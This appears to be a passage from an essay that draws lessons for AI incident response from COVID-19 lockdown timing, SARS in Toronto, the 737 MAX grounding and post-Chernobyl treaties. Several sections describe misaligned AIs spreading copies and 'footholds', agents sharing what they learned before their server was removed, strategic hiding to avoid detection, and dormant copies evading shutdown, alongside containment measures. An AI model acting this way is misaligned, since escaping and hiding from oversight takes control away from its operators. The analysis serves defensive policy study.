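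They might have, because fewer people would have been frightened. The researchers acknowledge that the public may comply less when it is less aware of the danger, and that officials face uncertainty, logistical problems and economic worries when they decide. A review by the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health adds that the model groups all restrictions together, so it cannot show which ones mattered, and that the results apply mainly to densely populated areas. The totals also stop on May 3, and people who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus later.

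Studies of other countries support the general result. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* found that acting a week earlier in England would have cut confirmed cases by 74% and total deaths by about 34,000 by June 1. Acting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93%. These figures fit steady doubling about every 3.6 days: if acting one week earlier leaves 26% of the cases, acting two weeks earlier should leave 26% of that, or about 7%. A study of Spain, *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, states that delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles infections and deaths.

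The American results fit this rule less well. If one week cuts cases by 53%, two weeks should cut them by 78%, but the model gives 91%. Total cases don't double at a steady rate in a country with many local outbreaks, each growing at its own pace.

Earlier action could also have shortened the lockdown or prevented it. In the English model, imposing restrictions one week earlier would have cut the full lockdown from 69 days to 35. The official British inquiry concluded that the government might have avoided a lockdown altogether if it had taken milder steps before March 16, such as isolating people with symptoms along with their households. BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the inquiry attributed 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of those in the first wave, to the final week's delay. The inquiry did not claim that the death toll for the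 whole pandemic would have been lower.

An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) disputes even the first-wave figure, arguing that one extra week cannot have saved half the lives. It cites an analysis of many studies which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. But the two numbers measure different things. People also stay at home voluntarily when they are afraid, so a legal order may add little to what they are already doing. The timing models move all changes in behaviour earlier, including the voluntary ones. They are therefore good evidence that delay led to more deaths, but much weaker evidence about what a government could have achieved by ordering a lockdown a week sooner.

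### Relaxing too soon

By late spring 2020, the restrictions were working in much of the United States. In the week ending May 2, each infected person in a typical large county infected about 0.8 others on average. At that rate, cutting infections a thousandfold takes about 20 weeks if each infection leads to the next after about 4.6 days. Many states began easing their restrictions after about seven weeks.

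Pei, Kandula and Shaman had warned that early case counts would give a "false signal" of success after restrictions were eased. In their model, confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks after restrictions ended, because people take time to fall ill and get tested. If the government then took three weeks to restore restrictions instead of two, 23,110 more people would die by July 1.

American cases did surge that summer, but they peaked in July, later than the model's projection of early or mid-June. The model's dates were unlikely to be accurate because it assumed that every county would relax restrictions on May 4 and that transmission would rise equally everywhere.

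Toronto had made a similar mistake with SARS, on a much smaller scale. The first outbreak there affected 257 people, according to CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, and strict hospital precautions curbed it. On May 14, 2003, WHO took the city off its list of places with local transmission because 20 days, twice the longest incubation period, had passed since the last known local patient entered isolation or died, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada. But some hospital patients had unrecognized SARS, and the virus spread again after hospitals relaxed their precautions. WHO put Toronto back on the list on May 26.

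The second outbreak ended within weeks. Hospitals isolated its last probable patient on June 12, and WHO removed Toronto from its list of areas with recent local transmission on July 2. Hospital staff already knew the disease, and patients with SARS still infected few people before showing symptoms. The resurgence in Toronto after a partial response was therefore temporary, while COVID-19 cases routinely rose again after partial responses.

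Governments did not always respond faster to the second wave of COVID-19, even though the disease was no longer new. The British inquiry found it "inexcusable" that the government repeated its spring mistakes in the autumn of 2020. Prime Minister Boris Johnson kept changing his mind about tougher restrictions, and England's second lockdown began only in November, after the government had lost control of the spread.

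The SARS virus still existed after people had broken every known chain of infection. AFP's *Chronology of SARS* (2003) records two later cases among researchers studying the virus, in Singapore and Taiwan, and another in December 2003 in a man in China with no link to a laboratory. These cases did not start another epidemic. Stored model weights pose a similar danger, because someone could run them again after an AI has been shut down.

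### What carries over to AI

Fraser and colleagues' condition suggests asking how many new footholds each of a misaligned AI's footholds produces before somebody closes it. Suppose a stolen key or running copy would lead to three more footholds if nobody interfered. The number of footholds shrinks quickly if defenders close each one after it has produced a tenth of these, but keeps growing if they close each one after it has produced nearly half, however thoroughly they deal with the ones they see.

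Nobody has measured either number for a real AI, and the comparison is imperfect because the formula treats infections as interchangeable. One administrator's password may be more useful than a hundred ordinary ones, and footholds can reinforce one another, as they did when OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned.

The point about delay applies more directly to AI. The server used by OpenAI's agents was removed eight days after the alert of June 27, 2026. In Fraser and colleagues' terms, everything the agents gained in those eight days was gained before isolation.

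Fraser and colleagues thought that health workers could estimate θ, the share of transmission that happens before or without symptoms, from the first few hundred patients. Although viruses evolve, that estimate will usually remain useful for some time because a virus does not choose when to cause symptoms. If some AIs hide strategically, early incidents will mostly involve the careless ones, and defenders who judge the danger from those incidents will expect far more warning than they will get.

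But people can switch off the machines that an AI runs on. An operator can stop every server in a data center at once, including those that show no sign of trouble. This resembles the restrictions in Sichuan more than the isolation of SARS patients, because nobody needs to know which machines are affected. It is also far quicker than persuading millions of people to stay at home, though it works only on machines whose owners cooperate.

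Defenders can also look for an AI before it causes trouble. Thompson and colleagues note that mass testing during COVID-19 found infected people who had no symptoms, and that finding them makes an outbreak easier to control when such people often spread the disease. A company could similarly search all its servers for unauthorized copies of an AI without waiting for an alert.

Knowing when to end the response would be harder with an AI than it was with SARS. People infected with SARS recover or die, so 20 days without a new case was reasonable evidence that a chain of infection had ended, although it misled Toronto. A copy of an AI can remain inactive on a disk, so no number of days without activity would show that it was gone.

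## International reaction to accidents: Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, aviation regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days, without negotiating any agreement. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments took five months to agree to warn each other about nuclear accidents, and eight years to adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. Removing an AI that had copied itself to many countries would also require governments to act at about the same time, so it matters why the response to the 737 MAX was so much faster.

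### The risk estimate after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused new flight software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. Many pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Eight days later the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sent airlines an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond to this kind of failure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows that the FAA had already decided the software needed a redesign. The agency let the planes keep flying in the meantime.

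In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. This was a weaker reason to ground the plane than the totals suggest, because it works out at roughly one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. At that rate, a fleet averaging 400 aircraft had only about a 2% chance of another crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected a fix.

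The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If one in ten had failed, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 20%. The FAA's guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognize and react to the problem. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

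The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* reports that FAA engineers also did not fully understand the MCAS software until after the Lion Air crash, and that the agency began asking Boeing detailed questions about it only in January 2019. An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later called for a substantial overhaul of how the FAA estimates safety risks, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

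In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between October and March, increasing the fleet by about 60%, to 387.

### Three days in March 2019

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all 157 people on board. The table shows how quickly airlines stopped flying the aircraft, some by choice and others under orders.

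| By the end of | Share of the fleet out of service | Airlines that had stopped flying it |
|---|---|---|
| March 10 | 1% | Ethiopian Airlines |
| March 11 | About a third | All Chinese operators, Lion Air and several others |
| March 12 | About two thirds | Most European operators, Turkish Airlines, Flydubai |
| March 13 | 98% | US and Canadian operators |
| March 18 | 100% | All |

The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until the afternoon of March 13. The evening before, its acting head said a review of the available data gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada's transport minister said on March 12 that he would still fly on the plane, then closed Canadian airspace to it the next day.

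Two pieces of evidence changed the FAA's position. Satellite data showed that the two planes had moved in similar ways, and investigators in Ethiopia found a part from the wing flaps in its retracted position. MCAS operates only when the flaps are up, so the part's position made MCAS a likely cause of the second crash too. The FAA's head of safety said that after seeing this evidence, he walked to the acting administrator's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet.

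The FAA was the last to act among regulators overseeing a large number of 737 MAX planes. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that every other country had acted before the United States, but Japan, Russia and Mexico acted a day after it.

Some FAA engineers saw similarities between the crashes and recommended grounding the plane sooner, while the investigation was under way, but officials decided against it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the relevant FAA standard, KTVZ reports. However, a government watchdog found that the agency had followed its procedures for assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday.

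### What changed between the two crashes

On March 12, most regulators understood the cause little better than the FAA had in December. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, called its suspension "a precautionary measure". It had no direct access to the investigation and considered it unusual for such a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents in less than six months. The Irish Aviation Authority's *IAA Statement* (2019) cited the "unprecedented loss" of two aircraft, without claiming to know why they had crashed.

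After the second crash, most regulators wanted evidence that the plane was safe, whereas after the first they had wanted evidence that it was too dangerous to fly. The FAA still wanted data linking the crashes. Its officials were frustrated that other countries had acted without such data, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. The second crash also cast doubt on the temporary remedy, since pilots had supposedly known for four months what to do.

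Companies and governments face the same choice after an AI incident. OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The rule should make responses faster, but it will probably also cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

### Why so many countries could act at once

No regulator needed another's agreement to ban the plane. Ireland used a law from 1993, and EASA's *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019) cites an existing power to order urgent safety measures. EASA's order also applied to foreign airlines that held an EASA certificate. Each airspace closure made the plane less useful to airlines elsewhere, which could no longer fly it to those destinations. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain, for example, turned around in the air.

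Regulators also knew exactly which planes to ground. There were 387 of them, operated by 59 airlines, and planes are easy to find. A plane posed no danger of crashing while it was grounded, and many airlines had other planes to use.

Governments could in principle do something similar with an AI by separately ordering data centers on their territory to stop running a particular model, if they had the legal power to do so and could tell which machines ran it. But these bans would reinforce each other much less than bans on a plane, which loses its European routes when Europe bans it. An AI banned from European data centers could still attack European computers from elsewhere.

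### Twenty months on the ground

In November 2018 a Boeing official had predicted that fixing MCAS would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The grounding lasted just over 20 months, until November 18, 2020, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Airlines still had to modify each plane and complete any required training before carrying passengers. China's regulator kept its own order in force until January 2023.

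Regulators cooperated much more in lifting the order than they had in imposing it. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union helped the FAA test the proposed pilot training. Experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, took part in a separate review of how the FAA had approved the flight-control system. Boeing changed the software to use two flight computers at once, and the FAA checked the new software in simulators, in an audit and in flight.

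The long grounding also exposed faults unrelated to the crashes, such as electrical wires that were too close together. Boeing's direct costs reached about $20 billion. Commercial pressure to resume flights must have been enormous, but the FAA had a list of seven safety issues to resolve and could test a repaired plane against it. Officials had no comparable public list when they lifted the order against Anthropic in June 2026.

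The experience may have made the FAA quicker to act. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded similar planes the next day. This is only one case, though, and the FAA may have acted faster because a missing panel is easier to understand than faulty software.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors. On April 28, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and the government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it for an explanation. Soviet officials did not give a full account until August 25.

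Governments moved quickly after the Chernobyl accident. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, they adopted the convention on September 26, five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later. It creates a system for reporting accidents that could spread dangerous radiation to another country, and now has 136 parties. Governments adopted a second convention, on helping each other after an accident, at the same time.

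Both conventions dealt with what happens after a reactor fails. Governments did not adopt a treaty on how countries build and run nuclear power plants, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996. Even this treaty is fairly mild, since members report on their own safety measures and review each other's reports but face no penalties for falling short. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

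Earlier attempts to limit nuclear technology had gone worse. The IAEA's *Years in Review* describes a 1940s American proposal for an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons instead. Three years of talks in a United Nations commission produced no agreement, and the first Soviet nuclear test effectively ended them.

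A duty to report accidents requires little of a government until it has an accident, while safety rules can require expensive changes at every plant and let outsiders judge its work. This probably explains much of the difference in speed. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is also an agreement to share information, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would limit AI computing.

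Information is not always easy to agree on, though, and limits are not always slow.

| Shock | What governments agreed | Time from the shock to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | To report accidents and help each other | 5 months |
| SARS, 2003 | Stronger duties to report outbreaks | About 2 years |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Limits on the chemicals responsible | About 2 years |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | A treaty on preparing for pandemics | More than 5 years |
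| Chernobyl, 1986 | A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants | 8 years |

The pandemic treaty took so long partly because it covers the sharing of virus samples and medical supplies, which is costly or sensitive. Its negotiators left the rules on samples unfinished. The ozone treaty came quickly because the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and governments had been discussing the problem for years. It still came 13 years after the first scientific warning in 1974.

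### Five proposed conditions

People looking for lessons for AI have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, a ready solution, an existing body that can organize talks, and governments with aligned interests. The list builds on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics coincide.

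The notification convention fits the list well. Nobody could seriously dispute where the radiation came from, and it had fallen on many countries. The Soviet Union and its Cold War rivals already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had experts both sides trusted. The IAEA had also written voluntary guidelines on sharing information after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, which gave negotiators a starting point. By comparison, the campaign for a treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even with a deliberately fast process outside the usual forums.

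However, the treaty on nuclear safety took eight years, even though the cause, the harm across borders and the IAEA were the same. These three conditions therefore cannot explain the difference between the treaties. A ready solution and shared interests might, but both depend on what a treaty requires of governments, so knowing how bad an accident was is not enough to predict the response from the list.

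Comparing nuclear accidents gives weak evidence that harm across borders makes new international agreements more likely. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, harmed no other country and led to no new treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but Japan suffered most of the damage, and the accident led only to a non-binding plan. However, the main conventions already existed by 2011, so governments also had less left to agree on.

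The 737 MAX fits these conditions less well. The FAA had a fairly clear idea of the cause after the first crash but let the plane keep flying, while other regulators grounded it after the second crash without knowing the cause. The existing bodies that mattered were national regulators, which could use their own powers without an international forum. The conditions seem more useful for predicting treaties than emergency action.

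Investigators can trace radiation to a failed reactor even when its owner says nothing, but the cause of an AI incident could easily be unclear, as it was at first to the players in RAND's exercise.

### Warnings that led to nothing

Chernobyl and the 737 MAX crashes are famous partly because people responded to them. Warnings that people ignored are harder to find, so anyone who studies only famous cases like these will conclude that disasters usually lead to action.

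Natural disasters allow a fairer test, since databases record them whether or not a government responds. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. They compared the number of disasters in each country from 2007 to 2011, and the resulting deaths, people affected and economic losses, with the country's long-term averages. They then measured how much each country's disaster policies had improved by 2011–2015, on a five-point scale covering 22 kinds of activity.

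Countries that had suffered more than usual did not improve their policies more. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan are both rich countries that had far more disaster deaths than their long-term averages, but Chile's score rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed. About three quarters of countries reported some improvement, so a researcher who picked a few badly hit ones would probably have found progress in most of them and might have credited the disasters.

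The results do not transfer neatly to AI. Governments graded their own policies, and a country cannot stop an earthquake the way it can ground an aircraft. Nohrstedt and colleagues also studied national policy over several years, so their results provide little evidence about emergency action in the first week or about treaties. A few responses could also have been very strong despite the average. But the study does undermine the general claim that a bad enough shock will produce reform.

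When regulators ignore a warning, the public may not find out if no further disaster follows. The public learned about the FAA's December 2018 estimate because a second 737 MAX crashed and Congress investigated. If Boeing had fixed the software in time, the estimate might have stayed in the agency's files, and few people would now describe the earlier Lion Air crash as a warning that regulators had failed to act on.

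Famous accidents may also make institutions look worse than they are, because an engineer who notices a fault and has it repaired before anyone gets hurt rarely makes the news. Public information about AI is similarly incomplete, since the public knows in detail how people responded to only a few of the lapses that California alleges at OpenAI.
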